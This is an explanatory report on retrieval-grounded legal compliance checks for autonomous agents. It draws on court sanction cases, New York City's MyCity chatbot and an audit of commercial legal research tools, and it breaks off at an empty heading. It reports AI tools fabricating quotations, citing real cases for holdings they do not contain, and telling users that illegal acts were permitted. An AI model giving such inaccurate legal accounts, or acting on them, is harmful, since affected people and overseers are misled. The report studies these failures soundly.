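# How reliable are retrieval-grounded compliance checks for autonomous agents?

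## What a retrieval-grounded compliance check is and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. A compliance check compares an action the agent proposes with the rules that apply to it, and then permits the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Some checks use rules that a programmer has written in code. In a retrieval-grounded check, a search program looks up statutes, regulations and court decisions, and a language model judges the action against what the search has found. Legal publishers have sold research tools of this kind to lawyers since 2023. A lawyer can catch a wrong answer from such a tool before acting on it, but when the answer permits an agent's action, the agent may act before anyone has read it.

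These checks are in demand because agents act quickly and without a lawyer to consult. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents for high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal actions even when their principal (the person or body they act for) orders one. Punishment after the fact is a weak substitute because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), immunity doctrines shield the government and its officers from much liability, and nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* leaves open which laws should bind agents, but it puts the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law first and allows an agent to take some legal risk.

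Something then has to work out what the law requires for each action. Asking a human lawyer every time would slow agents so much that the proposal would lose much of its appeal, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect the agent itself, or a specialist "AI lawyer", to find the applicable laws, reason about them, follow changes and consult people in hard cases. Having programmers translate a small set of legal rules into code, as older scholarship imagined, would leave out most of the law. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in the US Code of Federal Regulations alone. Models also can't be relied on to recall the law from memory. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules correctly to given facts 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time, according to O'Keefe and colleagues.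 These figures date from 2023 and newer models do better, but the gap between applying rules and recalling them is the basic reason to look up the text.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record the worry that automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. That objection assumes that the checks get the law right. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) places this empirical question within a wider research field, which includes measuring how far AI systems comply with the law in different domains and jurisdictions.

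### The steps of a check

For example, a state agency might use an autonomous agent to handle some of its unemployment benefit payments. One claimant still owes money because she once received more in food stamps than she was entitled to (an "overissuance" in the statutes). The agent is about to deduct the debt from her next unemployment payment.

Federal law lets each state decide whether to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Section 303 of the Social Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Provisions of State Laws*, restricts a state's unemployment fund to paying benefits, with listed exceptions. Under section 303, the state agency "may deduct and withhold" food-stamp debts but "shall" do so for child-support debts. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested research tools on this question, treats the food-stamp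 deduction as needing explicit authority in the state's own statutes. Alabama's code contains that authority, but Alaska's does not.

A check on the agent's deduction goes through six steps.

1. Describe the action. Software turns the pending deduction into a statement of facts: which state, what kind of debt, how much, how the debt arose. Later steps can use only what this description contains, and it can go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the case of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 and approves one at $4,800. Before payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it and is not valid when the money leaves.

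2. Form a query. The description becomes a search request, such as "Does Alaska law authorize deducting food-stamp overissuances from unemployment compensation?" A query without the state or the date invites texts from the wrong place or period.

3. Retrieve texts. A search program picks documents out of a large collection, by keywords or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together.

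4. Select passages. The model receives only part of what the search found, so filters and rankings decide which pieces it will see.

5. Apply the rule to the facts. The language model reads the passages together with the question and writes a conclusion with citations. Most rules contain several conditions. Some are arithmetic, such as whether 30 days have passed, and ordinary code can settle them; others, such as whether a conflict of interest is material, call for judgment. Every condition has to come out right. If a rule has six, and the check handles each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it handles all six correctly only about 74% of the time.

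6. Permit, block or escalate. In the design that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes, an act can satisfy the programmed version of a rule and still go to a responsible person, because a second evaluator finds it inconsistent with the rule's natural-language standard.

A false permission is a decision to permit an action that the rules forbid, and a false block is a decision to block one that they allow. Escalating the decision avoids both errors for the moment but takes somebody's time.

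The middle of this sequence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare it to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. If asked when a court decided an obscure case, a model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year, whereas a RAG system looks up the record and gives it to the model. This helps with such questions, but the system can still retrieve the wrong documents or misread the right ones. The same researchers found both kinds of error when they audited commercial legal tools.

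### Fabrication, misgrounding and omission

Fabrication means citing an authority that does not exist, or quoting words that do not appear in a real one. An authority is a statute, regulation or court decision cited as the basis for a legal claim. In the Alaska case, the check would permit the deduction by citing a section on recovering food-stamp debts that appears nowhere in the Alaska Statutes, or by adding an authorizing sentence to a section that lacks it. This happens at the fifth step, when the model writes its answer, and is presumably most likely when the search has returned nothing relevant. Of the three failures, it is the easiest to detect, because a person or a simple program can look up the citation and find that the section does not exist.

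Misgrounding means citing a real authority that does not support the claim or does not apply. Afane and colleagues put the Alaska question to Westlaw's AI survey tool, which answered TRUE and cited four real provisions. None of them authorizes deducting a food-stamp debt from an unemployment payment. One allows deductions for child support, another covers arrangements with other states and federal agencies about unemployment benefits, a third lets the state recover unemployment benefits it paid by mistake, and the last covers collecting food-stamp debts within the food-stamp program. The search found provisions on related subjects, and the model treated them as authority for the claim.

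A reader could have caught the error from the answer's own text, which described the first statute as one that "explicitly addresses child support" and made the state's power conditional on an agreement between the two agencies. Software that acted on the leading word TRUE would have missed both details and allowed the deduction, a false permission. This is an inference, since the tool was answering researchers and no payment depended on it. The researchers also had to fit their question into Westlaw's 300-character limit. A check built for agents could send a longer question, or refuse to permit anything without a quoted sentence that grants the power.

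Misgrounding can also occur after a successful search. STARA, a statutory research system from Stanford, answered the same question for Michigan by citing a section under which the state shares information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food-stamp program. It wrongly treated cooperation between agencies as permission to deduct. Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because spotting them requires opening the source, understanding it, assessing its authority and comparing it with the claim.

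Omission means leaving out an applicable rule, exception or later change in the law. It can be hard to notice, as Montana's code shows. Section 39-51-2208, in the text FindLaw gives as current to January 2024, requires the state in subsection (3) to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Subsection (7) forbids the deduction in any case that meets section 53-2-108(2), which is in a different title of the code, on social services. That provision, in the Montana Legislature's *Overpayment of assistance*, frees a recipient from repaying if the department's own error caused the overpayment, the recipient reported the possible error, and the department either denied it or failed to respond within 30 days. FindLaw's *Overpayment of assistance* shows that if a federal agency demands the money anyway, the department becomes liable for the claim and the recipient is exempt from the withholding.

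Suppose the Montana claimant reported the mistake and heard nothing for two months. A check that retrieves only subsection (3) would permit an unlawful deduction, even though its citation is real and its quotation can be accurate. A reader who sees the whole subsection might wonder about its opening words, "Except as provided in subsection (7)". But if the answer only paraphrases the duty to deduct, the reader has to redo the research to discover the omission.

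The check can fail at any of the first four steps. The description may leave out how the debt arose, so that nothing prompts a search for an exception about agency error. The query may be too narrow, or the collection may lack the second statute. The selection may also separate a rule from its exception. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) split their legal texts into 800-character pieces, and about 1,500 characters lie between the start of Montana's subsection (3) and subsection (7). With pieces that size, the search has to find two of them and then follow the cross-reference to a third. Afane and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they reviewed STARA's mistakes. When STARA wrongly gave a positive answer, they could check its reasoning and source against the code, but a miss came with no relevant provision.

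An omission can make a check block a lawful action as well as permit an unlawful one. Lexis+ AI's survey tool left Alabama off its list of states that allow the deduction, although Alabama's code expressly authorizes it, so a check that relied on the list would have wrongly blocked the deduction. If an action needs positive authority, missing the authorizing statute produces a false block, while missing an exception to that statute produces a false permission. Much of what agents do, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, is lawful unless some rule forbids it, so a check that misses the prohibition will permit the action.

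### Why legal retrieval is hard

Most search programs rank texts by how closely their wording or meaning resembles the query, but whether a legal text applies also depends on other factors, such as which state's law governs. States regulate the same subjects, often in similar words, and even STARA, which was built for statutes, twice cited provisions from the wrong state when the question named a particular one. An equally troublesome problem is that states may word the same concept so differently that a keyword filter misses it.

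A single section of a statute can contain both expired and current rules. Vermont's statute on extended unemployment benefits still includes an earnings test for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, directly above the test that replaced it. Both match a query about eligibility equally well. Outdated copies can cause worse errors. The Montana Legislature's *Overpayment of assistance* (2003) lacks the exception for agency error, which a 2007 bill added to both sections. In the 2003 version, subsection (2) was about fraud. A check that combined the current unemployment statute with the 2003 welfare statute would follow the cross-reference correctly but wrongly conclude that Montana exempts from deduction the people who obtained their benefits by fraud.

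Once the search has found exceptions and conditions, the check must read them closely. Under Utah's code, an administrative error by the department bars it from recovering attorney fees and costs, but the recipient still owes the principal. A check could easily mistake this for a waiver of the overpayment. Vermont allows its food-stamp deduction only if the two agencies have arranged for reimbursement of administrative costs. Whether they have is not recorded in any statute, so the description of the action must include that fact from the agency's files.

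Definitions can also be hard to retrieve, since a code may define a term far from the rule that uses it, or in another code. Montana's statute, for example, takes its definition of "uncollected overissuance" from the federal Food Stamp Act of 1977. Some rules are not in statutes. Afane and colleagues note that Utah, Oregon and Nevada recognize part-time work searches through regulations or policy documents, so a system that searches only statutes cannot find those rules.

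The authority of a court decision depends on which court issued it. A ruling by a state's highest court binds the lower courts in that state but not courts in other states, and a higher court can later overrule a decision without changing its text. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI that cited a real abortion case which no court had overturned. The model relied on that opinion's account of an older precedent, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking the status of the cited case would not have revealed the problem. Magesh and colleagues also warn that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may follow the general rule despite the retrieved passage, because it may have seen far more text about that rule in training.

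Sometimes the documents do not settle the question, because it is new or the authorities conflict. The check should then abstain, or decline to decide, which normally means escalating the question to a person. A system that always returns yes or no makes these cases look as certain as the rest.

### Wrong citations and wrong decisions

A check can cite the wrong source and still reach the right decision, or cite a sound source and reach the wrong one. If the check on the Alabama deduction cited a child-support statute, its reason would be bad but its decision correct, because another section of the code authorizes the deduction. Magesh and colleagues give a hypothetical answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count it as a hallucination even though the legal statement is true. The Montana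 check gives a sound citation but allows an unlawful deduction. Lexis+ AI left both Alabama and Alaska off its list, and a check that blocked deductions on that basis would have been right about Alaska and wrong about Alabama.

Much of what a lawyer needs is the citation, since a court will want to see it, while the claimant cares about whether the deduction was lawful. Error rates from audits of legal research tools therefore can't be used directly as rates of false permissions. Some of the bad citations they count would have accompanied correct decisions, and an audit that inspected only the sources an answer cites would pass the Montana check. A correct decision for a bad reason is still a warning, because the reasoning that happened to work in Alabama would permit the same deduction in Alaska.

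A false block is also easier to notice than a false permission, because it halts a task and gives whoever is waiting a reason to ask why. After a false permission, the agent carries on as usual. *Not Self-Decidable* examines a related error, in which a system certifies compliance that nothing has assessed, and describes the resulting missed violation as "silent and repeated across a fleet". The benefits agency would run the same check on every claimant with a food-stamp debt, so if the check missed an exception once, it would probably miss it each time the same facts came up. How serious that is depends on how many of the proposed deductions are unlawful and what share of those the check lets through.

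## Court sanctions and other reported failures

Most public evidence of these failures comes from courts, because opponents and judges can look up the cases cited in a brief, and judges often write an opinion when the cases turn out to be false. A federal judge in New York wrote the first widely known opinion of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023. Lawyers pressing an injury claim against an airline had used ChatGPT for research because their research subscription was limited. Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six nonexistent cases in their filing. When their opponents and the court challenged them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and had them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

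In *Mata*, ChatGPT was working as a general chatbot without a legal collection to search, so the case itself is weak evidence about retrieval. But the judge attached one of the invented opinions, "Varghese", to his order as an appendix. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, both initially took in its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they had replaced the text with a picture and a warning. Both services have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real case that has the same citation. A compliance check that searches such a collection could retrieve an invented opinion. If it tests whether a citation exists, it could also pass an invented case because a real case has the same citation.

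### *United States v. Farris*

By 2026 courts were finding false citations in work that lawyers had done with the legal publishers' own AI products. The fullest account is *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a two-level enhancement under the federal Sentencing Guidelines because he found that Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. Farris appealed the enhancement, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed an opening brief and a reply.

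The appeal judges first became suspicious because the file containing the opening brief had the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited for them:

- a sentence from the official commentary to the Guidelines, saying that merely being present or knowing of an offense does not make someone a participant;
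- a sentence from *United States v. Washington* (2013), saying that it is not enough to facilitate an offense without having authority to make decisions;
- a sentence from *United States v. Anthony* (2002), saying that there was no evidence the defendant had directed or supervised anyone.

All three sources are real. The judges searched other authorities for the same or similar wording and found none, so Howe did not appear to have mixed up his sources or made a copying error.

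The brief also misdescribed both cases. It cited *Washington* as reversing an enhancement like Farris's, but the court had upheld the enhancement. The court in *Anthony* did vacate an enhancement, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved, which was not an issue in Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor. The brief therefore contained three fabricated quotations and two misgrounded cases. A program that only tested whether the cited authorities exist would have missed all of these errors.

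Searching each source for the quoted words would have caught the three false quotations, but not the false accounts of the two holdings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who recently removed false quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an earlier Oregon case, someone deleted the fake cases but kept the propositions they supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A compliance system could easily make the same mistake by removing any citation that fails a lookup and then acting on the conclusion that remains.

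When the court asked, Howe admitted that the quotations came from AI, that no authority contained them, and that he had failed to review the draft properly. A member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to get a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and he repeated the process for the reply. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and that he had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career.

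Those six hours matter for any design that relies on a person to catch the check's mistakes. Howe had the false sentences in front of him the whole time, but they looked like ordinary quotations, and he would have had to open *Washington* to learn that the court had ruled the other way. An official who receives an escalated decision with the model's summary of the law is in much the same position, unless she also gets the sources and the time to read them.

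The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for his time on the appeal and sent its opinion to the court's chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent copies to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. Farris needed a new lawyer and new briefs, so his appeal took longer. The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. They also held that lawyers have to know a tool's risks even when a trusted company sells it, and cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues in support.

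The court did not try to establish how CoCounsel produced the false sentences, because its concern was Howe's duties. The software may have retrieved *Washington* and misread it, or drafted the passage without retrieving the case. *Farris* is therefore good evidence that a legal publisher's product can produce fabrication and misgrounding in real work, but it does not show which step failed.

Every one of the errors also helped Howe's client, probably because he was using the software to write one side's argument. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes statements from earlier decisions that AI is more likely to invent authority when little or none supports what the user wants, for example when a lawyer asks for a citation for an unsupported principle. An agent's check can reduce this risk by asking a neutral question. But if the agent writes the query itself and asks for authority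 to do what it has already planned, it is making the same kind of request as Howe.

### The range of errors and penalties

*Whiting*, which the same appeals court decided three weeks before *Farris*, grew out of a dispute over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. Bush, writing for the court, counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in two lawyers' briefs, excluding typing errors and anything arguable. Some of the cited cases did not exist, and others did not contain the quoted words or did not discuss the point. In one brief, the lawyers also wrongly claimed that the trial judge had imposed sanctions on his own initiative and without warning, although the city had filed a motion for them. This last error concerns the facts of the case, so its equivalent in a compliance check is a false description of the action.

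The two lawyers refused to explain how they had written the briefs and told the court that its order was void because a clerk had signed it. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them jointly responsible for their opponents' legal fees on appeal and double costs, as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports. The court never expressly found that they had used AI, but in *Farris* it listed *Whiting* among the AI missteps it had dealt with. These cases apparently do not always distinguish clearly between AI errors and other errors.

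Government lawyers make these mistakes too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026), Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer, defended a change to drug coverage in the military's health program. The plaintiff wanted to add documents to the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it made its decision. Renfer opposed this in a brief he had drafted using AI. The brief attributed quotations and holdings to three real appeals court decisions that do not contain them. One citation ran to page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

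Another of Renfer's quotations was close to what the court in the cited case had written. In *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, the appeals court said that judges reviewing an agency's action are "typically" limited to the administrative record, but that courts have generally been willing to look beyond it in suits under the National Environmental Policy Act. Renfer's version, in quotation marks, left out both the word "typically" and the exception. This small misquotation made the rule appear to have no exceptions, although this particular one might not have helped the plaintiff, who was suing under another statute.

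A filing can reach a correct conclusion even when its citations are wrong. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers noted that the legal contentions in Renfer's filings were valid, despite the false quotations and misstated holdings.

Renfer first called the errors clerical and mentioned AI only when the judge questioned him about each one under oath. The Eastern District of North Carolina limited its own penalty to a public reprimand because he had already lost his job and his reputation. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes a much harsher penalty in a New York trademark case, in which a lawyer filed false citations three times and the judge entered a default judgment against his client. The size of a penalty mostly reflects how candid the lawyer was and how often he filed false citations, so it is a poor guide to how badly the software failed.

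A more recent case also involves a legal research product. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an order of October 2, 2026 from the federal court for the Eastern District of New York. The court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An automated check does something similar by design, taking a legal proposition from a retrieval tool and acting on it with no further reading.

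### The database of reported cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 carried a professional sanction.

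Demir's breakdown from October 19 covers 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Misgrounding is clearly common in these filings. In 933 matters, or 42% of the total, somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The categories overlap because one filing can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists seven misrepresentations alongside the fabricated cases.

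The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. Demir is more pessimistic and points to experiments in which newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations than older ones.

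The last figures are certainly incomplete. Charlotin's total grew by 150 between October 10, when Vaquill recorded it as 2,184, and November 23. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, at most 117 of those additions can belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older cases added late. More will presumably be added. The fall from the first quarter to the third is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes besides better software. Lawyers may be checking their drafts more carefully after three years of embarrassing headlines. The remaining errors may also be subtler and go unnoticed more often.

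Most of the Americans in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 entries for people representing themselves. The best analysis of the lawyers is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which covers 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practicing alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

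A large firm may have junior lawyers and librarians who catch a false citation before anybody outside sees it, so Pfefferkorn's numbers don't show that small firms' software makes more mistakes. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. If that explanation is right, her numbers partly measure how much people check the software's answers before they reach the court. When an agent acts directly on an answer, there is even less checking than when a lawyer practices alone.

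Courts usually do not record which product was at fault. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named one. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Lexis's in three and CoCounsel in one. By Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 entries for lawyers named a tool as of October 2026, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named products sold to the legal profession. These counts do not show that the legal products are safer than ChatGPT, because far more people may have used ChatGPT and nobody has published how often lawyers used each product for court filings.

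### Why the cases do not give an error rate

Several things have to happen before a false citation becomes a reported case. The software has to produce it, the lawyer has to miss it, and then an opponent or judge has to notice and a court has to write about it. Roughly,

reported cases = *N* × *e* × *m* × *d*

where *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share of drafts with a false citation, *m* is the share of those that get past the lawyer, and *d* is the share of those that a court notices and reports. Only the product is known. Suppose lawyers and litigants had prepared a million filings with AI, with *e* at 10%, *m* at 25% and *d* at 10%. That would give 2,500 reported cases, close to the database's total. But 200,000 filings would also give 2,500 if *e* were 50%, *m* 50% and *d* 5%. These inputs are invented, and the point is only that the same number of cases fits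 an error rate of one draft in ten or one in two.

Even the cases that courts do write about are hard to collect. In early June 2026 the UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, while Lexis had put its hallucination warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw its own on 797. These counts all leave out an unknown number of false citations that nobody caught. Judge Numbers raised this problem in *Fivehouse*, where the plaintiff had spotted the errors. He wrote that some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and that not every client can pay a lawyer to examine each case the other side cites.

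The chance of detection also differs by type of error. If courts miss misgrounding more often than fabrication, misgrounding makes up a larger share of the errors in filings than of those in the database.

Omissions hardly appear at all, because opponents and judges start from what the brief cites. The few that do appear can be found by looking up a citation. Pfefferkorn notes that one of the database's categories is for cases that a later court has overturned, and the exception missing from Renfer's quotation was on the page he cited. When a brief leaves out a separate statute, the other side cites it, and the court rules on the point as an ordinary legal disagreement. Nobody asks whether a search program missed the statute. If the other side overlooks it too, the error may leave no trace. A judge who reviewed the Montana check's answer the way these courts reviewed briefs could find nothing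 to sanction.

The small number of omissions in the case reports is therefore no evidence that the tools rarely make them. An agency probably can't rely on complaints to find omissions either, since a compliance check usually has no opposing lawyer looking for the missing rule.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The closest public example of a deployed system giving false permissions is the chatbot that New York City launched on its MyCity website in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city said it drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about doing business there. In March 2024, reporters at the technology news site The Markup tested it by asking about things that city law forbids.

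The chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans discrimination by source of income. It also said that a business could refuse cash, which the city has required stores to accept since 2020, and that an employer could take a share of workers' tips. The Markup got the right answer about vouchers at least once, but when ten of its staff each asked the question, all ten got the wrong answer.

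A landlord who asks the chatbot whether he may turn away a tenant is using it as an agent would use a compliance check, to find out whether an action is allowed. In these cases the chatbot said that something illegal was allowed, though a person still had to act on the answer. The ten identical answers also show how one false permission can reach many users. The tests could not show whether the relevant page was missing from the collection, the search failed to find it, or the model misread it. They also don't give an error rate, because the reporters chose a handful of questions where a mistake would matter.

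They found the errors by asking questions to which they already knew the answers, instead of relying on complaints from tenants or waiters. The city kept the chatbot online after the story appeared, and then-mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that still needed fixing. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

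## Audits of commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, put 202 questions to the research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers, using much the same approach as the MyCity reporters. They publicly registered the questions on March 22, 2024, before the test, so they could not later keep only the ones that produced bad answers.

The researchers tested three products. Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) search large collections of statutes, regulations and cases. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only how-to articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without search, and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless it had to.

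The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 on general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam, well-known rules and how one Supreme Court case had treated another;
- 70 that depended on the place or the date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree or on which the law had just changed;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels;
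- 30 on simple facts about cases, such as the year of a decision or the judge who wrote it.

The 70 questions about place and date most resemble a compliance check, which requires finding the law in force where and when the agent acts. But few of the 202 questions are about whether a specific action is lawful.

### The scoring rules

Three people with legal training graded the responses by hand. They first marked each one as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made a response incorrect, even if the statement had no bearing on the question. They then looked at the citations in the correct responses. A response was grounded if its sources supported its main claims, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if it gave no sources for them. The published results combine these marks into three outcomes:

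- accurate: correct and grounded;
- incomplete: a refusal, or correct but ungrounded;
- hallucinated: incorrect or misgrounded.

A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, then scored 48 of the responses again and agreed with the original outcome on 85.4% of them, or 41. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

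where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when graders do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. That is good for legal work graded by hand, but two careful graders still disagreed on about one response in seven.

The scheme has a serious gap for compliance checks. Graders marked a response "partially correct" if it contained nothing false but left out relevant information or missed the substance of the question, and Magesh and colleagues counted these responses as correct in their final analysis. Their instructions give the example of a question about whether California police must tell drivers why they are stopping them. A response that says they generally must, without mentioning the California statute, is partially correct.

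Under these rules, the Montana check's answer would probably count as accurate even though it leaves out the exception for agency error. The study counts an omission as an error only when the missing law makes the answer false. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute against unauthorized camping on state land as good law, citing the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down.

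The results also don't distinguish fabrication from misgrounding. The graders judged citations only in correct responses, so a false answer counts as incorrect whether it misread a real case or invented a rule.

### Results

The percentages below come from Magesh and colleagues' counts for each tool. The last column shows the percentage of responses that were hallucinated after excluding incomplete responses.

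| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated 34 times, which gives them the same overall hallucination rate. But Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers, and nearly half of its complete responses contained hallucinations. If a compliance check escalated every question on which its tool gave an incomplete response, the hallucination rate among complete responses (last column) would be the better guide to the reliability of the remaining answers.

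With 202 questions, chance alone could move the 17% figures by about five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Response length may explain part of it. Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer response has more room for errors. An agent's check could ask for a short answer, but that would presumably reduce the number of false statements without improving the decision.

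Retrieval didn't help on every kind of question. On 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors in fair use, GPT-4, which had no retrieval, hallucinated once, while Westlaw's tool hallucinated nine times and Lexis+ AI never did. Retrieval helped more on 11 questions about recent changes in the law, where GPT-4 hallucinated nine times, Westlaw's tool six and Lexis+ AI three. These groups are small, but three hallucinations in 11 is a poor result for the best tool, since compliance checks would involve such questions whenever a legislature or court changed a rule.

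The tools handled false premises fairly well. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on four of the 22 false-premise questions and Westlaw's tool on five, and the researchers seldom attributed a hallucination to the tool agreeing with a mistaken user. This is mildly reassuring about agents that ask for legal authority supporting what they have already planned. But the graders accepted "I cannot find any information" as a correct response to these questions, and asking for one case is different from asking for a whole brief, as the lawyer in *Farris* did.

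### Kinds of error

Some responses reversed what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who takes the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court held the opposite in *Robers*, that the property returned must be what the bank lost, which was money. The case exists and addresses this question, so a program that checked only those two things would have found no error.

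One error by Lexis+ AI would have led directly to a false permission. The tool stated that police may search parts of a car where a wallet might be hidden if the driver can't produce identification. It relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* is the later decision that overturned *Arturo D.* and forbids the search. The Missouri answer would have the opposite effect, because a check that relied on it would block an action under a statute that a court had already struck down. Magesh and colleagues did not count how many errors would wrongly permit an action and how many would wrongly block one.

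Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. In one answer about the powers of courts of equity, it included an exception from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that issue. The decision appeared in the search results under the answer, but the sentence stating the exception had no citation. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after it writes the text and suppresses any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the overruled proposition stays in the answer without the citation that could reveal the error. A compliance check with a similar filter should also delete the proposition, or escalate.

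The tools also failed at different steps. The researchers compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to identify likely causes, though they could not see which passages the model had received. A response could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, which often had the right text but reasoned incorrectly from it.

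Retrieval can require legal reasoning. One bar exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence. A search based on a description of an agent's action can fail in the same way if the most prominent words in the description concern procedure but the applicable law concerns something else.

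### The publishers' replies and the retest

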